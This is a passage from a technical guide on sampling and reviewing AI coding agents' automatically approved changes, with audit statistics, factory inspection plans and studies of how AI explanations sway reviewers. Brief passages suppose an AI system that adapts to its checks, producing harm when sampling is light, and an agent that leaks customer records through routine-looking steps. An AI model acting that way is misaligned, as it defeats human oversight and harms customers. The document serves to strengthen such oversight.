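If auditors catch every bad change, it takes about 3,000 audits with no bad changes found to show with 95% confidence that the rate of bad changes is below 0.1%. At 20 audits a day, that is 150 working days. If auditors catch only 60% of bad changes, it takes 5,000 audits. The audits will probably all be clean only if the true rate is far below 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.05%, perfect auditors would find no bad changes in 3,000 audits only 22% of the time.

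If auditors find one harmful change, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. It becomes 6.3 if they find two and 7.8 if they find three. Finding one in 400 audits therefore gives a bound of about 1.2% with perfect auditors and 2% with the auditors in the example.

#### Pilots that found nothing

Several companies have justified automatic approval with a run of changes that nobody had to undo. Intercom, a customer-service software company, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes had no reverts. By the rule of three, the true revert rate could still have been as high as about 3%, so the pilot could not distinguish an excellent process from a mediocre one. It was large enough to rule out a rate like the 5.39% that Intercom gives for its human-written backend code, since 100 changes at that rate would all avoid a revert only about 0.4% of the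 time.

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a larger trial at Vercel, which hosts websites. A language model labelled each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes no longer needed a human reviewer. Engineers reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review, and 2 of 513 low-risk changes that were still reviewed. Vercel put the upper bound on the revert rate for changes that skipped review at 0.6%, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three, which gives 0.45%. Both figures are below the 1% safety threshold that Vercel had set.

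This is fairly good evidence about reverts but weaker evidence about harm, because reverts undercount harm, probably more so when fewer people have looked at the changes. If engineers revert only one harmful change in three, the upper bound on the harmful share from the same 671 changes is about 1.3%, which is above the threshold. The changes were also not a random sample, because authors could still ask for a review and 43% of low-risk changes got one.

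A pilot can also compare several cut-offs for automatic release. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) assigns each pilot task a cut-off at random and has an expert check every answer that passes. It then picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among released answers below a limit. The method tests all the cut-offs together, because trying more of them makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% chance of a wrong conclusion among the cut-offs. With five cut-offs, each gets 1% and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so 400 audits of one cut-off that find no errors bound its error rate at 1.15%.

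#### What not to do with an upper bound

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds as cautious estimates in later decisions can backfire. In the escalation rule, using the 0.75% bound as the chance that an unflagged change is harmful lowers the loss at which a review pays for itself from about $13,000 to $5,600, so reviewers spend hours on changes that don't warrant it. The bounds distort comparisons between types of change even more. A type with only 30 clean audits has a bound of 10%, nearly the risk of a flagged change, because so few of its changes have been audited.

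The paper recommends combining audit results with what people already know. Suppose similar systems have produced about one harmful change in 300, and the team gives that history the same weight as 300 of its own audits. After 400 clean audits by auditors who miss nothing, the team would estimate a rate of 1 in 700, or 0.14%. This estimate is better than the upper bound for the escalation rule, but the upper bound is still the right figure for a safety claim. The history is the weakest part of the estimate, so the team should record where it came from.

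### Why the number of audits matters more than the percentage

Organisations tend to set audit rates as percentages, but the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of audits. The table covers the case where auditors make no mistakes and find no problems for a month.

| Unflagged changes a month | Sampling rate | Audits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 6% |
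| 18,800 (the example's team) | 2.1% | 400 | 0.75% |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 2,500 | 0.12% |

The team with the highest sampling rate has the least precise estimate. Sampling a larger share of a small pool narrows the margin of error only slightly, by about 5% when the share is 10%.

A fixed percentage also makes the workload grow with the number of changes. If the example's agents tripled their output, a 2.1% rate would require about 60 audits a day instead of 20, and about 15 hours of reading. Twenty audits a day already gave a precise enough estimate, so the team could keep that number and let the percentage fall. This applies only to measurement, because the amount of harm that audits remove depends on the percentage. It also assumes that one overall figure is enough. A team that wants a separate bound of 0.75% for each of five repositories needs 400 audits in each.

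Track records measured in days have a similar flaw. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta's RADAR system merges an agent's changes automatically only if the runbook behind them has caused no production incidents for 60 days. In that time, a runbook that merges 10 changes a day accumulates 600 clean changes, which bounds its incident rate at 0.5%, while one that merges 2,000 a day accumulates 120,000, which bounds its rate at 0.0025%. Meta also requires a minimum number of merged changes, which is the more informative condition.

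### Auditing risky groups more heavily

A team can find more harmful changes with the same number of audits by sampling riskier groups of changes at a higher rate. Suppose that a tenth of the example's unflagged changes edit configuration, rules or instructions for agents, and that this tenth includes two of the three harmful changes.

| Group | Changes a day | Harmful | Audits a day, equal rates | Audits a day, weighted | Changes that each weighted audit represents |
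|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration, rules, agent instructions | 94 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Everything else | 846 | 1 | 18 | 10 | 84.6 |

Over 20 days, the weighted sample contains 4.5 harmful changes on average, compared with 1.3 at equal rates. But the raw results overstate the overall rate of harmful changes, so the team must weight each audited change by one divided by its chance of selection. If perfect auditors find four harmful changes in the risky group, where each change has a weight of 9.4, and none in the other group, the estimate is about 38 harmful changes out of 18,800, or 0.2%. Dividing the four finds by 400 audits would give 1%, five times too high.

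Weighting makes the estimate sensitive to a single find in the lightly sampled group. One harmful change there would represent about 85 and raise the estimate from 0.2% to 0.65%. This is why the arrangement reduces the standard error only from 0.28 percentage points to 0.24. The estimate is most precise when the number of audits in each group is proportional to the group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's rate of harmful changes. Here, that puts about a third of the audits in the risky group instead of half. A team that mainly wants to find harm should put more of its audits there.

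*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow a project's rules, validated its automated checks by having two people audit 150 of the 823. They deliberately took extra checks from small projects, so any overall rate weights each project by its share of the 823.

#### A threshold that moves with the audits

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines this weighting with a confidence threshold. An auditor sees every decision whose confidence score is below the threshold, plus a random share *γ* of those above it. The aim is to keep the share of errors that nobody audits near a chosen level *α*.

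Each error found in a random spot-check raises the threshold by *η*(1 − *γ* − *α*)/*γ*, where *η* sets the step size, and each error found below the threshold lowers it by *ηα*. With *γ* at 2% and *α* at 20%, one error found in a spot-check raises the threshold by 39*η*, which is as much as 195 errors found below the threshold lower it. The steps differ so much because an error found by a 2% spot-check represents about 50 that nobody looked at.

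The method makes no assumptions about how errors arise or how good the confidence scores are. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unaudited errors differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of errors. This guarantee is useful when errors are common, as in their two tests on judging unsafe chatbot responses, where 30% and 21% of the items were errors. Harmful code changes are much rarer. In the worked example, with ten harmful changes a day and *γ* at 2%, it would take at least 50 working days before the method could guarantee a result within ten percentage points of the target.

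A variant limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions, which is close to the escape rate. Its guarantee instead improves as the number of decisions grows. At 1,000 changes a day, getting within 0.1 points still takes at least 50 working days. Both versions assume that auditors are never wrong. If auditors caught 60% of errors, the real share that escapes would be higher than the method's figure.

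### Sampling plans from the factory

Long before software teams faced this problem, factories used *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector tests some items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than a fixed number are defective. This method suits a codemod or migration that arrives as one large set of edits. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 50 of 200 edits and releases the set only if they find no harmful ones. If 10 of the 200 are harmful, a perfect reviewer would still release the set about 5% of the time, and one who catches 60% of the harmful edits they read would release it about 20% of the time. If only 2 are harmful, even a perfect reviewer would release the set more than half the time.

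Agents usually produce a steady stream of changes instead of batches. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, credits H. F. Dodge with the first sampling plan for such a stream, in 1943. The plan works only where inspection doesn't destroy the item, which is no obstacle with code. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out its rules:

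1. Inspect every item until *i* in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f*, picked by sampling.
3. On finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

The share of items inspected in the long run depends on the defect rate *p*. Let *Q* = (1 − *p*)ⁱ, the chance that *i* items in a row are clean. A spell of full inspection lasts (1 − *Q*)/(*pQ*) items on average. A spell of sampling lasts 1/(*fp*) items, of which the inspector examines 1/*p*. Dividing all inspected items by all items gives

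share inspected = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ).

The table uses *i* = 50 and *f* = 5%. Its last two columns show how many harmful changes get out for every 100 submitted.

| Harmful share | Share inspected, perfect auditors | Released per 100, perfect auditors | Released per 100, 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32% | 6% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 41% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.9 | 6.8 |

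With perfect auditors, the plan releases at most about 3 harmful changes per 100 on average, whatever the incoming rate. Engineers call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. It holds because, when quality is bad, the auditors inspect nearly every change and remove the harmful ones. It no longer holds when auditors miss harmful changes. If they catch only 60%, the misses delay the return to full inspection, and even full inspection lets through the other 40%.

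False alarms increase the amount of inspection. If auditors wrongly reject 3% of harmless changes and each rejection triggers full inspection, then at the example's rate of 0.32%, the share of changes inspected rises from about 5% to 21%. A second person should confirm each rejection before it triggers full inspection.

Full inspection also takes more time than most teams have. At a 5% harmful rate, each spell of full inspection covers about 240 changes, which take 60 hours to read. The example's team has ten hours a day left after handling escalations, so a spell would take six working days, and the agent's unread changes would have to wait. The plan is therefore more practical for one agent or one type of change at a time, where pausing automatic release is equivalent to stopping the production line.

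Meta handles runbooks in broadly the same way, according to Adams and colleagues. A runbook qualifies for automatic release with a clean record and loses it after an incident or too many reverts. But Meta apparently doesn't audit runbooks at random, so *f* is in effect zero, and a runbook returns to full review only after someone notices damage. PagerDuty suggests periodically putting a group of changes back under full human review, to see whether the group's good record was partly due to lenient early users.

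### Where factory sampling fails

*Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines a production process to be in *statistical control* when every item has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Software agents' changes don't meet this definition, because the chance of a defect varies from change to change and defects are not independent of one another.

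Harmful changes come in clusters, because one bad instruction can put the same fault into every change an agent makes for a task. Suppose 400 audits cover 40 tasks with ten changes each, and every task is either entirely sound or entirely faulty. The audits then provide only 40 independent observations, and the bound is 7.5% instead of 0.75%. In general, with *m* audits per cluster and a correlation *ρ* between them, the effective number of audits is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Auditing one change from each of many tasks is therefore better than auditing many changes from a few tasks. Clustering also has an advantage, because finding one harmful change can lead the team to all the related ones.

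The chance of harm can also change suddenly when a company replaces the model behind its agent, and all the earlier audits were of the old system. At 20 audits a day, a month of audits can only bound the chance of harm at roughly 0.7%, so a team that changes models monthly will never get near 0.1% by sampling alone. Stark (2026) says in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that his company, Ona, treats a new model as a material change to its approval policy and requires a senior manager to approve it explicitly. That is sensible, but the approval provides no evidence about the new model.

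Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still limits the outgoing defect rate when the process is not in control, but the limit can be much higher. Suppose a process produces only clean changes under full inspection and only harmful ones under sampling. With *f* at 5%, an average of 19 harmful changes go out before an audit catches the next one, and 50 clean changes then restore sampling. Harmful changes therefore make up 19 in every 70, or 27%, compared with the 3% limit under statistical control. A system that adapts to its checks might behave this way, although no ordinary factory does.

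Some harms are too rare or too severe to control by sampling. If one unflagged change in 100,000 would destroy a customer database, the example's system would produce one about every 106 working days, but reviewers auditing 2.1% of unflagged changes would see one only about every 20 years. Clean audits therefore provide almost no evidence about such a risk. Fixed escalation rules, backups and staged releases protect against it better.

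Other harm takes time to appear. An auditor who reads a change on the day it merges may be unable to tell that it will corrupt records at the end of the quarter. Outcome data have the same limitation, since a 60-day record like Meta's omits harm that takes three months to appear. A team can partly correct for this by re-examining some audited changes after 90 days, using the logs and incident reports, and by excluding recent changes from any rate based on outcomes.

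### Audit rates in published practice

Companies that have described automatic approval in 2026 say a lot about how they choose changes for it but little about auditing those changes afterwards. The accounts from Meta, Vercel, Intercom and Ona describe no random human audit of automatically approved changes. These companies rely on reverts, rollbacks, incidents and engineers' complaints. PagerDuty plans to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes, but it gives no sampling rate and had not switched on automatic merging when it wrote in July.

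North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, comes closest to a working scheme. His company, Rewind, backs up customers' cloud data and has an AI reviewer that can approve low-risk changes alone. The company's quarterly review includes reading a sample of the bot's comments to check whether its judgement has drifted, though he doesn't say how large the sample is. Reading the comments rather than the changes themselves won't reveal faults the bot missed, because it won't have commented on them.

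North also reports that when a person reviewed a change the bot had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time. These changes were not a random sample, because the reviewers had chosen to review them or someone had asked them to. The agreement rate also has the same weakness as any approval rate, since a person who approves nearly everything will agree with the bot whether or not it is right.

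*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* gives the only explicit rate in these sources, 18% (150 of 823). That was a one-off check of a benchmark, not a daily rate for live changes, so a team that wants a daily rate will have to derive its own.

### Choosing a rate and revising it

The steps below use the worked example, in which 0.32% of unflagged changes are harmful and auditors catch 60%.

1. Decide what rate of harm would change the policy. Suppose the organisation would end automatic release if more than 1% of unflagged changes were harmful.

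2. Work out how many audits could show that the rate is lower. With no finds, 3/(0.6 × 1%) gives 500. But at the true rate, 500 audits would come back clean only 38% of the time, so the plan should allow for a few finds. With up to two, the team needs 6.3/(0.6 × 1%) = 1,050 audits and has a 67% chance of passing.

3. Divide the number by the time available. At 20 a day, 1,050 audits take about ten and a half weeks. If the agent's model will change sooner, the team needs more audits a day or has to settle for a weaker claim.

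4. Check the load. Twenty audits a day put the team at 80% utilisation. If that is too much, it is more honest to announce a weaker bound than to read faster.

5. Draw the sample by random number after each change is submitted, and record its chance of selection. Auditors shouldn't be able to swap a long change for a short one, and the team should count unfinished audits, since the ones people put off are probably the hard ones.

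6. Write down the alarm and the response before starting. Vercel did this for its trial, which would have ended if reverts or rollbacks passed three times their usual rate, or if the team turned against it. For audits, the response to a confirmed find might be to search for related changes, and the response to two finds in ten working days to pause automatic release for that group.

7. Raise the rate after a new model, a new set of instructions or wider permissions. Going from 20 to 30 audits a day for two weeks gives 300 audits of the new system, at 90% utilisation. Going to 40 would use all the team's time, so it would have to hold back part of the agent's output.

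8. Lower the rate only when the record covers the current system and the remaining audits would still expose a serious rise soon enough. At 10 a day, the same alarm rule needs 20 working days instead of 10 for its 90% chance of detecting a tenfold rise. At that level of harm, about 600 harmful changes would go out in the meantime.

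## What a reviewer needs to see

Whether a change arrives by escalation or random audit, a reviewer can reject it only for a fault they can see or work out. For example, if a one-line edit raises a time limit from 5 to 30 seconds, the reviewer can't tell from that line whether anyone wanted a longer limit, which services use it, or what happens while those services wait. If the review tool doesn't supply these facts, the reviewer has to search for them or guess.

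The table lists seven items that help reviewers reject harmful changes. The times are assumptions, chosen to add up to the 15-minute review in the worked example.

| Item | Harm it can expose | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A change that solves the wrong problem, or one nobody wanted | 0.5 |
| The conflict that brought it here | The particular fault that one check suspects and another missed | 1 |
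| What changed | Faulty logic, missing safeguards, edits unrelated to the goal | 5 |
| What it can affect | Damage to other programs that rely on the edited lines | 3 |
| Evidence that it works | Behaviour that nobody tested | 3 |
| Who or what made it | Faults shared with other changes from the same task or model | 0.5 |
| How to undo it | Damage that remains after the edit is gone | 2 |

The goal of a change takes seconds to read, and reviewers value it most. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites research in which engineers ranked the reason for a change as the most important thing to know and got it mainly from the description. Without the goal, a reviewer can only judge whether the code looks sensible. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers checked short functions that each contained one planted bug, without being told what the functions were supposed to do. Detection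 rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much specialist knowledge each bug required. The test was tiny and used language models, but a person who doesn't know the rule that a change breaks has the same problem.

*CG-Diff* (2026) cites a finding that reviewers grasp the reason for a change fairly easily but struggle to relate it to the rest of the code. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), ordinary review tools give little help because they don't show which other parts of the program depend on the edited lines. A list of those parts is probably the most useful addition to a review tool, though it mainly helps reviewers who know that code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites evidence that the share of reviewers without expertise in a piece of code is strongly related to the faults found there after release.

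Passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent may write the code and its tests from the same misunderstanding. Reviewers seem to know this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports how willing reviewers said they were to accept a change that had passed its tests, with no further explanation. For changes meant to improve performance, willingness was 23% if a person had written the change and 12% if an AI had. The evidence entry should therefore record what the tests covered, whether they failed before the change, and what nobody tested.

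Reviewers also draw conclusions from who wrote the change. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), one reviewer concluded that a change probably had tests because its author had run the firmware test framework for years. An agent has no such reputation, so the useful facts are its model version, its instructions, who set the task and whether that person has read the result.

The reviewer can use the entry on undoing a change to judge how large *L*, the loss in the escalation rule, could be. The entry should include how long the reversal takes and what it won't repair.

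### What reviewers at Microsoft report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked Microsoft developers how AI has changed code review. They interviewed 24 people, most chosen because they review unusually many changes. They then surveyed a random sample of developers who comment on code. They sent 28,130 invitations in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses (9%). Each question went to only some respondents. For example, the last two columns of the table come from about 240 to 320 people who had reviewed code professionally before AI tools arrived.

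| Problem | Met it at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Extra time spent on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
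| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Reviewers could once settle most doubts by asking the author, but some authors now can't explain their changes. Several interviewees described authors who just passed review comments on to their agent. One reviewer said he used to go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked, but now has to check every change as if an intern had written it.

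In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was partly because automated checks now remove many small faults, which frees reviewers to think about design, and partly because there is too much code to read line by line. The second reason is worrying because more respondents reported a rise in subtly incorrect code than a fall. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people normally view their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

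Newman and colleagues tried four measures of AI use and exposure and found that none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it. Even so, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse.

Respondents also picked the two most helpful of the non-AI remedies they had used or seen. Self-review by the author before submission came first (27%), just ahead of giving reviewers more context on the author's intent and decisions (26%). Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code (19%) and blocking oversized changes (11%) followed. Widely used remedies had an advantage in this ranking because people could only choose remedies they had used or seen.

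The ranking shows what developers find helpful, which may differ from what helps them catch faults. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system at Meta that analyses AI-written changes and lets authors merge some of them after self-review, without a colleague's review beforehand. Engineers later reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones. The higher figure may rest on very few reverts, and nobody had traced a defect to a self-reviewed change. Still, these results don't justify replacing a colleague's review with self-review. Using self-review as an extra step before a colleague's review, as the Microsoft respondents recommend, carries less risk.

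### How much code to show at once

The common advice that a reviewer should read no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006, described in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change passed 200 lines. The study's other recommendations are to read no faster than about 500 lines an hour and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

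Defects found per thousand lines is a poor measure of how well people review, because it also depends on how many defects the code contained. Suppose a reviewer finds 3 of 5 defects in a difficult 100-line change, and 6 of 10 in a 1,000-line change that is mostly repetitive. The catch rate is 60% in both, but the defects found per thousand lines fall from 30 to 6. Reading speed has the same problem, because simple code is quicker to read and has fewer defects to find. The Cisco figures are therefore better treated as a record of past reviews than as a tested limit on reading speed. At 500 lines an hour, a 15-minute review covers 125 lines, which is a reasonable first check on a team's time estimates.

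In later experiments, researchers planted faults, so they knew what there was to find. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) had 28 developers and students review two unrelated edits to a small game, either combined in one pull request or separated into two. Reviewers of the separated edits raised fewer false alarms, but they found no more defects and understood the purpose no better. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Both groups read the same amount of code, so the experiment tested the effect of mixing purposes rather than the effect of size. Di Biase and colleagues cite another study from 2019 in which people reviewed small changes significantly better than long, complex ones.

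Whether reviewers find a fault also depends on where it sits in the change. *First Come First Served* (2022) used a five-file change with two planted defects. Its 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a defect in the first file than in the last, according to *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026). Most review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect whether anyone catches the fault. Putting the riskiest file first is an easy improvement.

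Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%, so with ten more files they fell by about 60%. This may be because reviewers spread their attention more thinly, but large changes also tend to include many files with the same mechanical edit, which need no comment.

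The same study found the fewest later bugs in changes of around ten files. This is weak evidence for an ideal size, because the researchers counted a file as buggy if the next change to it was part of a bug fix, and more than half of all files met that test. They advise against aiming for ten files.

Large changes are still a problem when an AI reviews them. Pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot tend to merge faster, but the advantage shrinks as the pull requests get longer, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues found that published studies contradict one another on whether agents write larger changes than people do, so a team should measure its own. It has better grounds for requiring each change to have one purpose than for setting any particular limit on lines.

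### When more context makes review worse

Missing context is the one serious problem in the Microsoft table that has clearly become less common. 20% of respondents said descriptions lacked context more often than before AI, while 47% said less often. Yet more respondents than not said they now spend extra time on poorly explained changes. One interviewee suggested that AI now writes descriptions for changes that would once have had none, which may reconcile the two results. Interviewees complained that these descriptions often leave out why someone made the change.

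A longer description is therefore not always better. Maddila and colleagues illustrate the difference between a summary and an intent. The summary "Added a 5-second timeout to the external API call" repeats what the code shows. The intent is to stop the application from hanging when an outside service doesn't respond. Knowing this, a reviewer can ask whether five seconds is short enough and what the user sees after the timeout.

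Long descriptions also use up capacity. At about 240 words a minute, a 600-word description takes two and a half minutes to read. Adding that time to each of the example team's 80 daily reviews would raise utilisation from 80% to 93%. None of these studies measured whether longer descriptions raise the catch rate. A team could find out by randomly assigning short or long descriptions to its planted tests, though it would need about as many tests as the comparison of busy and quiet days.

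Explanations can also steer reviewers. In the Cisco study, authors annotated their code for the reviewer in about 15% of reviews, and reviewers found almost no defects in these. Either the authors fixed the faults while writing their notes, or the reviewers only checked that the code matched the notes. According to AgileConnection, the researchers read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers argued with the notes or looked beyond them. But nobody assigned the notes at random, and the company that analysed the data sold the review tool.

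Extra material can add work for reviewers even when it's meant to help. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which an AI wrote fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Total time in review rose by 3% when the tool showed reviewers the fixes, though this could be chance (p = 0.095). Reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes as well as the original code, so Meta hid the fixes behind a click.

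Highlighting the riskiest lines saves reading time only if the highlights are in the right place. ARCTIC ranks the regions of a change that most need a person's attention. In a test on 208 changes with a known problem, at least one of its top five findings was in the right place for about 10% of the changes, compared with 3% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. Someone who read only the highlighted regions would usually miss the known problem. It is safer to let the reviewer read the change before seeing the highlights. Similarly, the reviewer in a random audit shouldn't start with a list of the checks the change passed, because that invites automation bias.

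### Reviewing the plan, each action or the finished result

A person can review an agent's work before it starts, while it is under way or once it is finished. People reject plans far more often than single commands, as the Claude Code figures showed, and a plan is also the easiest thing to change because no code exists yet. A reviewer in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) said that reviews went much more smoothly when the team had agreed on the solution beforehand. Such agreement may be becoming less common. In the Microsoft study's table, 44% of respondents agreed that authors now discuss design with them in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed, although the text of the paper gives different figures.

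Reviewing a plan can't catch faults that the agent introduces later. Automated checks need finished code, so the team also can't use them to decide which plans to read. Reading plans for all 1,000 daily changes in the example, at three minutes each, would take 3,000 minutes, twice what the team has. Plan review works better when one plan covers many changes, as in a migration, or when the task itself is clearly risky, such as altering access permissions.

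Requiring approval for each action gives the reviewer a last chance to stop something irreversible, such as deleting a database. But the reviewer sees one step at a time, and the harm may come from several steps together. An agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder and publish that folder an hour later, with each step looking routine. Approval prompts are best reserved for actions that a fixed rule identifies as irreversible.

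If a change is risky enough to need a person, that person should also review the finished result, because only the result contains the faults that will take effect. The reviewer can then compare the result with the plan. One engineering manager at Microsoft asks his team to write down the design and the reasons for it, and to keep that document with the change.

ARCTIC automates a similar comparison. One model uses the developer's conversation with the agent and related documents to infer what the developer wanted. Another, without access to that material, describes what the code does, and a third scores the gap between the two accounts. This can expose missing work and edits that nobody requested. On 118 changes that people had graded on a five-grade scale, the system chose the same grade 64% of the time. It was good at recognising very close and very poor matches, but it correctly graded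 only 7 of the 20 changes that people had rated as moderately off target. A middling score is therefore a reason to read the change carefully.

### A review packet for one disputed change

The packet below is for an invented online shop. An agent has proposed a one-line configuration change, and two automated checks disagree about it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question to decide | Is it safe for the refund service to repeat a request up to three times? |
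| Goal | Fewer failed checkouts when the payment provider responds slowly. Requested by the checkout team. |
| Conflict | The risk model rates the change as low risk. The language-model check found that refunds use the same setting. |
| What changed | One line in the shared payment settings: maximum retries, from 0 to 3. |
| What it can affect | Checkout and refunds. Checkout requests carry a number that prevents double charging. Refund requests have no such protection. |
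| Evidence | In a replay of 10,000 recorded checkouts, failures fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. No test covered refunds. |
| Made by | A coding agent, on a model version introduced three days ago. The engineer who set the task has not read the edit. |
| How to undo it | Restoring the old value takes two minutes. It does not recover money refunded twice. |

The question comes first so the reviewer knows where to focus. The goal shows that nobody intended to change how refunds work, and it suggests a better fix, giving checkout its own retry setting. The conflict entry reports both findings because a reviewer who saw only the low-risk rating might well approve the change.

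The reviewer needs to see the edit itself to confirm that it matches the goal and includes nothing else. The edit is small enough to pass any size limit, so the reviewer also needs to see what it can affect to recognize the danger. If the provider completes a refund but replies too late, the refund service will send the request again and the customer may get the money twice.

The evidence entry includes the successful replay because the checkout team has a real problem to solve, but the missing refund test matters more for this decision. The entry on who made the change shows that nobody who knows the task has checked the result. The new model version is also a reason to look for similar edits by the agent in the past three days. The last entry shows why the team shouldn't just release the change and watch what happens.

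The packet leaves out the agent's own argument for the change, since whether such reasons can be trusted is a separate question. It links to the full test log and the other files. Reading the packet takes about a minute, which leaves most of the 15 minutes for the refund service's code. The reviewer should check there whether refunds lack protection against duplicates, because the decision depends on it and the language model that reported the problem could be wrong.

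## Written reasons from the system and from the reviewer

A *change rationale* is the reason the proposing system gives for a change, and a *decision rationale* is the reason the reviewer gives for approving or rejecting it. In experiments, reading a machine's reasons has mostly made people agree with it more, whether or not it was right. Having to write their own reasons seems to make people better at telling good suggestions from bad, although the evidence for this is more limited.

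### What change rationales do to reviewers

A system's written reason for a change is useful if reviewers who read it stop more harmful changes without rejecting more harmless ones. If the reason is only persuasive, reviewers approve more changes of both kinds. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if some of the proposed changes are harmful and the researchers count decisions on those changes separately.

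Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions). In most earlier studies the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have looked like an improvement.

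All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations added no measurable benefit. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with only the confidence score and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to trust the AI less.

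A Harvard Business School experiment came closer to the conditions of a busy review queue. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 real proposals, making 3,002 decisions. Evaluators worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from an AI, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Those with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the AI's recommendation. Both kinds of help led to better decisions than working alone, as judged by in-depth expert evaluations. Adding rationales increased agreement further but did not improve decision quality any further.

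*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The newer version found that the AI's rationales suppressed "productive overrides", where a person correctly goes against bad advice. Evaluators who read the rationales rejected more proposals that an expert panel would have passed. A coding agent gives reasons for approval instead of rejection, so the same effect in code review would let more harmful changes through. Expertise may not protect against this, since the 2025 version found similar effects in experts and non-experts.

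More persuasive wording doesn't help either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often when it came with an explanation, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not measurably change.

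Explanations can also make people disagree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an AI that guessed from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gendered words instead of job-related ones, but these overrides were no more accurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations made parole decisions fairer, but its researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and its explanations, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the result applies to real systems.

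### When a reason makes checking cheaper

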